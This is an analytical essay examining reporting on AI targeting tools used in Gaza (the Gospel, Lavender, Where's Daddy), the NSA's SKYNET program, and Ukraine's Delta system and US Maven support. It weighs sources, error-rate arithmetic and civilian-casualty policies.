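The pace of the first week is weak evidence about the software. Zitun reports in *New Target Detection Capabilities Ease Advance of IDF Ground Forces* that the directorate already had several thousand targets in Gaza on file when the war began. Elliott cites an official count of 3,600 targets hit in the first 100 hours and concludes that staff were nominating about 36 an hour, but that is the rate of strikes, and staff may have nominated many of those targets months earlier. His point that there was little time to check each target is stronger, since old entries need rechecking too. He guesses that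 about ten military lawyers were available at any time, which would have left each of them 17 minutes per target. A former military lawyer replied under the essay that not every target needs a lawyer's review, and that unnamed sources deserve more caution than Elliott gave them.

### More targets and more civilian deaths

The number of civilians killed depends partly on how many deaths commanders will accept for each target, not just on the length of the target list. Suppose that analysts have files on 100 houses, each linked to one militant. The estimated number of civilian deaths is zero at 20 of the houses, between one and five at 30, and more than five at the other 50. If the limit is zero, commanders may strike 20 houses. If they raise it to five, they may strike 50 with the same software. Suppose the software then doubles the list with the same mix of houses. If the estimates are right,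 the extra strikes would kill no civilians under the limit of zero, but up to 150 under the limit of five.

A security official who had worked on earlier operations told +972 Magazine that a house marked Collateral Damage 5 used to be approved as a target only if a senior Hamas commander was known to live there, but that officers could now mark the home of any Hamas fighter. The same investigation reports that commanders knowingly accepted hundreds of civilian deaths in an attempt to kill one Hamas leader, a decision that does not require AI.

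But the software probably made the looser policy more practical, because an order to strike junior fighters' homes can lead to thousands of attacks when finding those homes takes little work. Briefers promoting the centre told the Jerusalem Post that before 2019 nobody would have followed up a vague clue about a low-ranking militant, and that the unit now had the resources to do so. Critics and the military agree on this, making it one of the better-supported claims about the system.

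Policy has a clearer role in the strikes on high-rises and public buildings, which the sources call "power targets". By the military's count, these made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets struck in the first five days. The army had publicly defined the category in 2014, five years before it opened the target centre. Human Rights Watch lists power targets among what the Gospel identifies. +972's sources used the category, along with tactical targets, tunnels and family homes, to classify everything Israeli aircraft struck, but the only Gospel output they specified was recommendations to attack private homes, "among other things".

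One former intelligence official told +972 that every building in Gaza has "something of Hamas in it". If that is even roughly true, a program could link buildings to Hamas correctly every time and still be nearly useless for deciding which ones to attack, so someone has to decide how strong a link must be for a building to become a target.

### The claim of greater precision

The IDF argues that the Gospel makes attacks more precise. In the November 2023 statement, a senior intelligence official said that it allowed attacks with "minimal damage to non-combatants", and in its 2024 article the military says that its tools make analysis less prone to error. The argument is reasonable in principle, because an analyst who sees all the relevant reports about a building is less likely to miss the one showing that a family has moved in. The IDF has not published error rates from before or after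 it adopted the software, which would show whether this happens.

"Precise" can also refer to how accurately a bomb hits its target. In his 2022 speech, Kochavi described a strike in the north that destroyed ammunition on one floor of a seven-storey building, hurt no civilians and left the building standing. The Gospel helps identify buildings to strike but doesn't aim the missile, and even when it identifies the right building, the occupants may be the wrong people. On 10 October 2023, Israel bombed an apartment building in Gaza's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood and killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but wasn't there at the time. It isn't known whether the Gospel had proposed the building.

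Kochavi also claimed that recent conflicts in Gaza had caused two civilian casualties for each combatant, the lowest ratio in the world. By late November 2023, authorities in Hamas-run Gaza had counted 14,800 dead, and the IDF estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. Those figures imply between four and fourteen civilian deaths per militant. This range is rough, since some dead militants lay uncounted under rubble, and it covers every kind of attack. Still, the ratio was much worse than Kochavi had claimed, even though the military had more experience with the software. This suggests that the orders mattered more than the software. Two days after the Hamas attack, the IDF spokesperson Daniel Hagari had told reporters that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy".

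*Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that the military had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. According to an investigation published by the NZ Herald, senior officers had fiercely debated the quality of intelligence gathered by AI, and whether anyone was scrutinising its recommendations closely enough, since years before the war. Those officers were better placed than outsiders to compare the recommendations with what the military later learned about the buildings.

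## Lavender and Where's Daddy: scoring and locating people

The IDF uses Lavender, its counterpart to the Gospel for people, to organise intelligence about Gazans it suspects of belonging to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. A second tool, Where's Daddy, reportedly alerts officers when a person on their list has come home. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, first made both names public. The journalist, Yuval Abraham, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools.

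Most of the article's new information consists of claims by unnamed officers. The Guardian also published the allegations, but its report relies on the same witnesses, because +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, and three said that the air force used unguided bombs against junior militants. The 20-second check, probably the best-known detail, comes from one officer, whom Abraham calls B.

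### A score from 1 to 100

According to the officers, engineers gave Lavender data on people the military knew to be militants. The software identified characteristics they shared, looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and people who scored above it became possible targets. Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender uses positive unlabeled learning, and suspects the Gospel does too.

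Evidence from outside the six interviews supports this part of the story. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, the head of the signals-intelligence agency Unit 8200, described a "target machine" that would raise a person's rating for sharing a chat group with a known militant, or for often changing phones or addresses. In February 2023 the head of the unit's AI centre, whom Abraham calls "Col. Yoav", gave a lecture about a tool that rates people by their similarity to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, that the tool had found commanders of Hamas missile squads during the May 2021 operation, and that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or another program built on the same technology. The second is plausible because Abraham writes that the military developed Lavender for the current war, two years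 after the May 2021 operation.

Sariel's examples also show how war can make a score less reliable. Changing address may be a useful clue in peacetime, when most families stay put. But on 13 October 2023 the IDF ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to go south within 24 hours. Phones broke, ran out of power or passed from one relative to another. Unless engineers corrected for these changes, a model trained before the war would have found many more civilians who matched its pattern for militants. Nobody outside the military knows whether they did.

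The training examples may also have been faulty. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender, said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry in the training data. A model trained on such examples can flag a rescue worker, and a test against similarly labelled data would count that as correct.

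B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that officers lowered the threshold for attack on days when too few people scored highly enough. The figure of 37,000 was the number of people marked "at its peak". B. also said that when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers, who helped the Hamas government but didn't really endanger soldiers.

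### Twenty seconds

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without finding out why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

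For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. An officer could usually tell from a voice recording. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checked dozens a day, and added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

The check could catch some errors, because a woman's voice meant that the software had probably picked the wrong person or phone. But B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check could not catch these errors, because any male civilian would have passed it.

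At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks would take about 206 hours, or less than three working days for a team of ten. The practice appealed because it saved time. One officer who defended it told Abraham that an analyst's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior fighter. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A tired or vengeful analyst can make worse choices than a model, but his comparison leaves out the analyst required by the old procedure, who had time to read the file.

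In B.'s account, the 20 seconds were spent only on deciding whether the person was a target, though some retellings describe them as the whole decision to bomb. Permission to strike still depended on an estimate of harm to civilians, and the officers' claims about that estimate are at least as serious.

### Waiting for someone to come home

Before a strike, officers had to locate the person. They told Abraham that the surveillance systems could easily link almost anyone in Gaza to a family house. Tracking programs, including Where's Daddy, followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them got home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. One source called this "broad hunting" because staff copied names in bulk from the lists of suspected militants.

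Another source said he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. If so, a fairly junior officer largely decided whom to attack by choosing whom to track. The officers agreed with the IDF that Hamas operates from civilian buildings, but they said that there was often no military activity in the houses hit in these strikes, and that the military attacked people at home because they were easiest to find there.

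Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that sends such alerts and could not confirm any other technical details. The confirmation is valuable because it doesn't depend on Abraham's six officers, but it doesn't establish how many strikes followed an alert.

According to Human Rights Watch, the tool tracks mobile phones. Two common ways to locate a phone are to estimate its position from the cell towers it connects to and to gain access to its GPS data. Human Rights Watch considers neither method accurate enough by itself to guide a precise attack. If a tower estimate places a phone within 200 metres of its owner's house in a refugee camp, that circle may contain hundreds of homes. The estimate is fair evidence that the phone is back in the neighbourhood, but it can't reliably place the phone in a particular building. GPS narrows the circle, but neither method shows who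 is carrying the phone.

Three kinds of error are possible: Lavender may mark the wrong man, it may mark the right man while his brother has the phone, or the right man may come home with the phone and leave before the bomb falls. Abraham reports several strikes in which officers hadn't checked the target's location in real time and he was not in the house. The sample behind the 90 percent figure tested only for the first kind of error, so even a perfect score would not rule out the other two.

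### Fifteen or twenty civilians

One officer said the army allowed strikes that it expected to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked. Another put the limit at 15. According to Abraham, the IDF had authorised no civilian deaths when it assassinated low-ranking militants in earlier wars. For comparison, he cites Peter Gersten, a US general in the campaign against Islamic State, who said the accepted number of civilian deaths for a low-level commander was typically zero and that he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

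B. said that in the first week officers hardly counted the people in a house because they couldn't tell who was at home. He said the limit on civilian deaths then fell from 15 to five, which made attacks on family homes very difficult, and later rose again. The limit was far higher for senior commanders. One source said that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths in the attempt to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, on 17 October 2023.

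The officers disagree about how long the mass strikes on junior militants lasted. A., who served in a target operation room, said that the high limit applied for most of his time there. E. told +972 Magazine that the army bombed junior militants only in the first week or two, then stopped to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The blanket approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. If both accounts are right, the approval came as the strikes it was meant to speed up were ending. Another officer said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking tools some weeks later, when ground forces entered Gaza. The officers may have worked in different units and seen different parts of the campaign, but their disagreement is a reason not to attribute every strike on a home that autumn to Lavender.

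The article's sources agreed that by the time it appeared in April 2024, the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for attacks on their homes, partly because of American pressure. A week later, Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* described the practice in the present tense.

United Nations figures give some support to the claim about homes. In the first month of the war, 6,120 of the dead, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families. One would expect this if the air force often bombed houses with families inside. The figures can't show whether an analyst, Lavender or the Gospel had picked the address.

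The IDF also used phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target. Human Rights Watch describes a system that divided Gaza into 620 blocks, tracked more than a million phones and coloured each block according to how many residents had left. Officers told reporters that the results influenced which weapons they used. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like data from this system in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website, including population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm where the data came from. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and a system that counts phones can mistake a family whose batteries have died for one that has left, making their house appear safer to bomb.

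### What the military denies

The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on the members of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF also said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. UPI (2024) reported that Nadav Shoshani, a military spokesman, publicly defended Lavender on 7 April. The IDF has therefore publicly acknowledged that Lavender exists and is used in intelligence work, and the dispute is over what it calculates and how officers used the result.

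| Question | The officers, as Abraham reports them | The IDF | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that scores people by likeness to known militants | A database that cross-references existing sources | A database could hold scores, but the IDF denies using AI to make such predictions |
| What does a listing mean? | From about the third week, something close to an order | Never a sufficient basis for a target | Yes, if practice departed from the rules |
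| Who checks identity? | An officer confirms that the person is male | An analyst examines each case independently | No, for the strikes the officers describe |
| How many civilian deaths? | A fixed number for every junior militant | An individual assessment for each strike | Only if the assessment came down to comparing an estimate with the number |
| Which weapons? | Unguided bombs for junior militants | A suitable munition each time, and a clear majority guided | Yes, since junior militants were only some of the targets |
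| Why strike at home? | Officers found people there most easily | No policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes | Yes, if the number killed this way was smaller |

Elliott notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second check. He explains the conflict over the Gospel by saying that the IDF describes the rules and the officers describe the practice, which would also fit here. Mimran and his co-author Gal Dahan call the use of tools like Lavender a "very preliminary" part of the process and say that lawyers and senior intelligence officers review the recommendations afterwards.

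The IDF's denial of any predictive system is harder to accept because Col. Yoav, an officer responsible for AI in Unit 8200, told a university audience that the military had a tool for finding "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Perhaps a separate model calculates the scores and Lavender only stores them. The IDF's description of Lavender would then be accurate, but the separate model would still contradict its wider denial. Or the IDF may distinguish between rating a person's likeness to militants and predicting that he is one. That is a fine distinction, and an officer who treats everyone above the threshold as a militant ignores it.

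The IDF adds in its article on these tools that staff regularly update the database and verify its data. It doesn't explain how often, or what happens to an entry when a phone changes hands.

### What 90 percent right would mean

Many readers of Abraham's article have calculated that if 90 percent of Lavender's choices were right, then 10 percent of the 37,000 people it marked, or 3,700, were marked wrongly. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on three assumptions.

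The officers' test result of 90 percent applies to the list of 37,000 only if both used the same threshold. They probably didn't, because the sample came about two weeks into the war, the threshold moved, and 37,000 was the peak. People who enter the list only when the threshold drops are weaker candidates by the software's own scores. Suppose that 25,000 people were above the threshold at the time of the test, with 90 percent correctly marked, and that a lower threshold later added 12,000, with 70 percent correctly marked. The list would then contain 2,500 errors from the first group and 3,600 from the second, or 6,100 in all. That is an error rate of about 16 percent, even though the test result was accurate.

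The 90 percent figure also depends on a fair sample. If the staff drew 300 names at random and found 90 percent right, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2,400 to 5,000 errors among 37,000 names. How the staff decided who was right is a bigger worry than the sample's size. If they checked Lavender's choices against the same intercepted calls that Lavender had used, they could easily have missed a phone that had changed owners. If they knew the software's answer in advance, automation bias may have led them to agree with it.

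Finally, the sources must mean the same thing by "wrong", but they used different tests. The sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, police and ministries, while B. took the 10 percent to be people outside the military wing. A police clerk may be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its armed wing. The IDF itself says that a lawful human target must be a member of an organised armed group or take a direct part in the fighting. If one in ten of the 33,300 "correct" entries were people like the clerk, another 3,330 people would be on the list in error, and the total would pass 7,000.

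The assumptions could also be wrong in the other direction, since the staff may have tested a generous threshold and counted every doubtful case as a mistake. Nobody can tell without seeing the sample.

The number of errors is not a count of deaths, because marking someone only made a strike possible. The tracking tool still had to find him, and the expected harm had to be below the limit. The officers said the army also spared junior militants in high-rise buildings, because reaching one would have required an expensive guided bomb. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 dead in the first six weeks, so even if all of them had been on Lavender's list, most of the people on it would still have been alive in late November.

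The figure of 3,700 also excludes people near the target. If the software correctly identified a man and the bomb killed him with his wife and children, his case would still have counted as a success in the sample. Even with an error rate of zero, civilian deaths could run into the thousands, given a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

### SKYNET and the search for rare people

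A tool that marks the wrong person 10 percent of the time may seem poor or impressive, depending on how many militants there were to find. An older American program shows why. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of secret National Security Agency slides, describes an experiment that used records of mobile phone use in Pakistan to find couriers, people who carry messages for militant groups. The analysts started with a handful of known couriers and looked for others who used their phones in similar ways. They could scan about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

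For the test they used seven couriers and 100,000 randomly chosen phones. They set aside one courier at a time, trained the software to tell the others from the random phones, and then checked whether it could find the one they had left out. The method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules. According to the NSA slide, the software gave a false alarm for 0.18 percent of the random phones while missing half of the couriers.

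A slide heading calls that false-alarm rate "very low". Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) applied it to all 55 million phones and got about 99,000 false alarms. The slides don't give the number of real couriers in Pakistan. If there were 1,000, the software would find 500 of them, and only about one alert in 200 would point to a real courier.

The same calculation looks quite different with the figures for Lavender.

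| | SKYNET's test result applied to Pakistan | Lavender, if 90% of 37,000 was right |
|---|---|---|
| People or phones scanned | 55 million | 2.3 million |
| People correctly flagged | 500 (if there were 1,000 couriers) | 33,300 |
| People wrongly flagged | 99,000 | 3,700 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.18% | About 0.16% |
| Share of flags that are right | About 0.5% | 90% |

The false-alarm rates are almost equal, though Lavender's would be higher if the calculation left out small children, whom the software presumably rarely flagged. The precision differs enormously because members of armed groups are much more common in Gaza than couriers are in Pakistan. The IDF says Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, which would be more than one in 100 residents.

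The 90 percent claim could be true, although critics who know the SKYNET story sometimes think it absurd, but only if there were enough militants. For 33,300 of the 37,000 entries to be right, at least 33,300 people in Gaza must have met the definition. If the armed groups had only 30,000 members, then 7,000 entries would have been wrong even if the software had found every member, and its precision could not have been higher than 81 percent. Lowering the threshold to keep up a supply of targets is therefore dangerous, because each reduction leaves fewer militants to find, while far more civilians remain who could be wrongly identified.

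The same effect appears when officers look for a smaller group. Suppose they wanted only 2,000 experienced fighters, and a model found all of them with the same false-alarm rate of 0.16 percent. It would also flag about 3,700 other people, so only about a third of those flagged would be experienced fighters.

Nextgov also reports that the NSA claimed a false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent in certain instances. Over 55 million phones, that rate would produce 4,400 false alarms, and if the software still found 500 couriers, about one alert in ten would be right. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate may both be too low. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that a test is far too optimistic if the analysts use the same records for training and testing, according to ZME Science. The slide shows that they held out the couriers, so his objection would apply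 only to the 100,000 other phones, if at all. The miss rate is a rough estimate because it was measured on only seven people.

SKYNET apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He often travelled to conflict areas as a journalist, so his phone may well have moved like a courier's. The software could have measured that similarity correctly, but only someone who knew his job could tell that it was not evidence he was a courier.

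Accounts of SKYNET often claim that it killed people. Benton Institute's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* relays a commentary that links the 55 million phones to a remark by a former director of the NSA and the CIA, "we kill people based on metadata". The remark is good evidence that the US used phone records in choosing whom to kill, and the test shows that software scored phones, but neither shows that anyone died because of a SKYNET score. The false-alarm rate doesn't show this either. An analyst can reasonably use such a tool by reading through the top of its ranked list and discarding most of it. The officers claim that this reading stopped with Lavender.

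### A legal study and other Israeli tools

A score based on behaviour raises a legal difficulty even when it is accurate. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, and Human Rights Watch argues that Lavender in effect reverses the presumption by rating a whole population for suspicion. It adds that the algorithm's criteria come from data that is probably biased and incomplete, rather than from the legal definition of a target. The military could fairly answer the second point by saying that the analyst, not the software, applies the definition, but only if the analyst does more than listen for a man's voice. Human Rights Watch also concedes that it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or what other intelligence it used with them.

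Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, asks the narrower question of how far a commander may rely on such recommendations, particularly when facial recognition supplies some of the data. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israel was using facial recognition widely in Gaza, with images from checkpoints, cameras and drones. Andersin suggests that the military may use it to recognise people already in its database, which would address one weakness of phone tracking, that people can lend their phones to others. She infers the link to Lavender from a commander's remark about locating "dangerous" people from a list.

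Facial recognition software compares two images and returns a probability that they show the same person, so its users also have to choose a threshold. The right threshold depends on the setting. Identifying someone is much easier at a well-lit checkpoint, where a guard can look at the traveller, than from a drone's view of a street. Andersin concludes that, depending on the environment, the technology can make identification more accurate and help forces comply with the law. She recommends that commanders learn more about how these tools work and take enough time to verify the targets that algorithms generate.

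Andersin warns that the reporting on Lavender is limited and hard to verify. In her own summary, she writes that Lavender generated "at least 37,000" recommendations in the first six weeks, but B. gave 37,000 as the peak of a number that kept changing. She turns a maximum into a minimum, so multiplying her figure by an error rate gives a minimum number of errors that the original source doesn't support.

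Andersin, citing Bloomberg, describes another program, Fire Factory, as using data on approved targets to calculate how much ammunition each needs, assign thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. Mimran and Dahan describe it as combining target development with the analysis of weapons. Elliott considers that combination dangerous because he thinks the staff who choose weapons should be clearly separate from those who decide whether something is a target. The former military lawyer who replied to his essay disagreed. In his experience, intelligence and operations staff work closely together for good reason, and separating them would increase the risk to civilians. If Bloomberg's description is right, Fire Factory receives targets only after somebody has approved them, and its main risk is that old approvals will be used in a new war without being checked again.

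Even after its October 2026 update, the IDF article on intelligence software names only two tools, the Gospel and Lavender, and doesn't mention language models or the companies whose computers might store or process the data. But its rules cover all tools that the military has "developed, acquired or utilized", so an analyst who used a commercial language model to summarise a suspect's calls, or searched recordings on a company's cloud servers, would have to meet the same requirement of independent review. Readers can't tell from the article whether analysts meet it. A supplier may not know either. In the American case, for example, Anthropic cannot read what military users type into Claude.

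## Ukraine's networked targeting

Ukrainian forces find and attack Russian targets with the help of Delta, a military system that grew out of a shared digital map. A drone crew that films a Russian gun often can't hit it, and the artillery or attack drones within range may belong to another brigade. Delta lets the crew mark the gun on a map that those units also see. AI searches some of the drone video, while people and ordinary software do much of the other work. Ukraine discusses Delta far more openly than the United States discusses Maven, but most of the figures on Delta come from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which owns the system and is using it in a war.

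### The shared map

*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), traces Delta to 2014, when a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka was using drones to help aim artillery. Sightings were relayed through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time the guns could fire. The volunteers began putting sightings on a digital map, and NATO helped pay for the work, but the army kept relying on paper maps for years. When Russian columns approached Kyiv in 2022, Aerorozvidka's co-founder Yaroslav Honchar used Delta to combine military intelligence with tips from civilians who had seen tanks pass their houses. The ministry took Delta over in 2023, and by the summer of 2025 the whole military used it as a common system.

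Troops enter many sightings by hand. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, Delta's map can also take in data from sensors, trackers, radars and satellite providers. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, written almost three years into the full-scale war, explains that every object on the map has a classification, an image and details of its source, so users can contact the person who reported it. Delta also keeps old entries. One officer showed New York Times reporters the record of a Russian howitzer, with the date of the first sighting, the number of attacks on it and the units responsible. Such records can keep the next unit from wasting a drone on a gun that is already disabled. This is ordinary database work, and it may save as much time as the AI does.

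Many artillery units also use Kropyva, a separate battle-management program. CSIS found that Kropyva and Delta share data but are not fully integrated. Delta can also send information to TOPAZ, the Polish fire-control system in the Krab howitzers that Ukraine operates. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta "fully integrates every single drone, every sensor and every shooting platform" into one network. Ukraine may have closed the gaps since the CSIS assessment, but Driscoll was also arguing that American forces had fallen behind, which gave him a reason to overstate Delta's integration.

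### One soldier, six steps

In its explainer, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence uses the same six steps as US doctrine and says that AI shortens them without replacing any. Méheut and Konovalova watched one target pass through most of these steps at an underground command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment. Software drew green frames around Russian equipment on the live video, blue ones around Ukrainian forces, and orange ones where it was hard to tell the two apart. Then a red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a line of trees.

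| Step | What happened at the command post | Who or what did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A red frame appeared around the soldier | Image recognition, with troops watching the screen |
| Fix | A duty officer entered his coordinates, and a marker appeared on the map | A person, then ordinary map software |
| Track | Troops had live drone video | The ministry says AI video analysis helps here; the reporters don't describe it |
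| Target | Nearby units could see the marker, and three attack drones took off | The ministry says ranking algorithms help choose a weapon; the reporters don't mention one |
| Engage | The first drone missed | The reporters don't describe how it steered |
| Assess | The officer sent the location and a video of the attack to two other units | A person, using ordinary file sharing |

Avengers, the ministry's image-recognition program, almost certainly produced the frames. It runs inside Vezha, Delta's tool for watching and analysing drone video. This is the best-supported use of AI in the chain, and the evidence that AI sorts or assigns targets is weaker. The New York Times reporters write that Delta "distributes the targets" to thousands of drones, which suggests automatic assignment, but the scene they describe would need only a shared map and an officer who forwards a file. Delta's developers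 were still building software to coordinate the whole sequence from reconnaissance to confirmed destruction when CSIS studied the system. Drone crews planned their flights in Mission Control, an application that looked like a spreadsheet and kept crews from jamming one another or flying the same mission twice. None of these functions requires AI.

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, showed the reporters an assistant called SPECTR that links to Delta and answers commanders' questions. As of August 2026, commanders were due to test it "soon" for planning attacks, so it can't have contributed to the speed Ukraine had already gained.

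The size of the speedup depends on when timing starts and stops. The ministry's figure of 15 to 20 minutes for manual work covers the time from an observer's sighting to opening fire. A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps told the New York Times that it used to take at least 20 minutes from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds, and now takes three to five. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* presented this battalion's artillery figure as a national figure for drones. In Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool*, Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, said that before Delta it could take up to 72 hours to pass on the data for a strike. Perhaps he meant targets that went through several headquarters. None of the three estimates separates the effect of AI from that of the map.

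### What the official figures count

Ukraine's published figures cover very different things, including targets detected and targets hit. They appear in Ministry of Defence of Ukraine releases, including *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* and *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, and in news reports that repeat the ministry's claims, such as Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) and Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs* ("Ukrainian defence companies will train their own AI on the Avengers Labs platform").

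| Date | Official figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 12,000 a week | Pieces of equipment that Avengers detected in video from drones and fixed cameras |
| October 2025 | 2.2 seconds on average, 70% "accuracy for unique units" | AI detections of equipment |
| October 2025 | Over 130,000 in two months | Targets confirmed as destroyed or damaged |
| July 2026 | 200,218 in June | Confirmed drone strikes, including those on shelters, and enemy drones shot down |
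| July 2026 | More than 8 million a month | New objects that troops added to the map |
| August 2026 | 70% of "all enemy targets" | AI detections in more than 100,000 drone video streams a month |

The ministry has kept the 70 percent figure but changed what it describes. "Unique units" probably means the ministry counts each vehicle once, however long it stays on screen. This makes a large difference, because a tank in view for 30 seconds appears in hundreds of frames, and software that missed it in most of them could still get credit for finding it. "All enemy targets" is much broader and includes infantry, who are harder to see than tanks.

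Even the broad version can apply only to video that Avengers analyses. In July 2026 the ministry said that Delta carried more than 75,000 video streams a day, or about 2.25 million a month. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both releases, the 100,000 that Avengers analyses each month are less than 5 percent of the total. The software may get the most useful streams, but it can't be finding 70 percent of all the targets Ukrainian cameras film. If the testers relied on people to mark the targets in recorded video, a hidden gun that those people overlooked would not have counted as a miss.

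The 12,000 weekly detections may include the same vehicle more than once, such as a truck that drives past two cameras, and the ministry doesn't explain how it handles repeats. Comparing the 8 million monthly entries with the 600,000 that CSIS reported earlier doesn't show how much Delta has grown, because CSIS counted only enemy objects.

The strike figures have a different weakness. Delta records them for ePoints, a scheme that rewards drone units for confirmed hits, so units benefit from the hits they report. Confirmation should catch many exaggerations, but part of the rise in the monthly total, from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, could come from units recording more of their hits. According to the same release, Delta collected 820,000 reports on the results of attacks over the past year. If the monthly total of hits rose steadily, the first half of 2026 alone would have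 produced about 900,000, so the two figures must count different things.

The ministry has other reasons to publish impressive numbers. It licenses AI training data to Ukrainian and foreign companies through a platform called Avengers Labs, which holds 5 million labelled frames. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Britain signed an access agreement in August. *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine's Delta battle system* (Allison, 2026) quotes Delta's technology chief saying that several countries want the system itself and that the first should receive it next year. Ukraine could still be right about how good its software is, and allies with access to the labelled frames could check part of the claim by running the software on footage it wasn't trained on.

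### "Points of interest" from Wiesbaden

The United States also gave Ukraine the locations of Russian forces, some of which it had found with Maven. A New York Times investigation (2025) described how this worked at a joint American and Ukrainian headquarters in Wiesbaden, Germany. American officers put coordinates on a secure cloud, sorted by priority. They did not say how they had found each one, in order to protect their sources. When Ukrainian officers asked why they should trust the list, General Christopher Donahue told them not to worry about how the Americans had found out.

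The Americans argued over whether to call these locations targets. Some officers preferred "intel tippers", because Russian units moved and somebody would have to verify the information on the ground. Major General Timothy Brown settled on "points of interest". One US official explained that an officer could then truthfully deny having passed Ukraine a target. The term was partly evasive, but the objection about moving units was sound. A Ukrainian crew given only coordinates had to rely on an identification made in another country from evidence the crew couldn't see.

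Manson's book is the main source on Maven's role in Ukraine's targeting. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day in 2022. That day may have been exceptional, and the figure does not show how many targets were hit. It is also unclear whether analysts had already removed false detections. If they had not, and 30 percent of the detections were correct (the best score Manson gives for Ukraine before retraining), only about 80 would have been real. If they had, most could have been real. The team started with more than 1,500 algorithms and kept about two dozen for Ukraine, which suggests that it rejected many that performed badly.

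Manson also connects Maven to the HIMARS rocket launchers that the US supplied in 2022. In *Command & Deploy*, a review of her book, David writes that Ukraine used the rockets "with" Maven against ammunition depots, fuel stores and command posts. Maven helped supply the target locations but didn't steer the rockets. A depot is easier to hit this way because it will probably still be there hours after a satellite photographs it. David reports that upgrades a year later helped Ukraine find mobile missile launchers and radars, which is harder because their locations can be out of date within minutes.

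Washington also limited where it would help. The New York Times reports that in 2022 the US Navy could share points of interest for Russian warships just outside Crimea's territorial waters, and that in October the CIA began secretly supporting drone attacks on the port of Sevastopol. Targets on Russian soil remained off limits until Russia attacked the Kharkiv region in May 2024. President Biden then approved an "ops box", a zone in which Ukraine could fire American weapons with help from Wiesbaden. It reached about 50 miles into Russia, less than his generals had requested. A longstanding policy had barred the CIA from giving intelligence on targets inside Russia, but the administration then let the agency request exceptions for particular operations. Biden widened the box late that year after North Korean troops joined the fighting.

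*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a peer-reviewed study for the US Army War College, concludes that the American military and intelligence services "became part of the Ukrainian kill chain" and that Washington couldn't always control how Ukraine used what it received. Jones worked from published Western sources, so the study isn't independent evidence of what happened at Wiesbaden.

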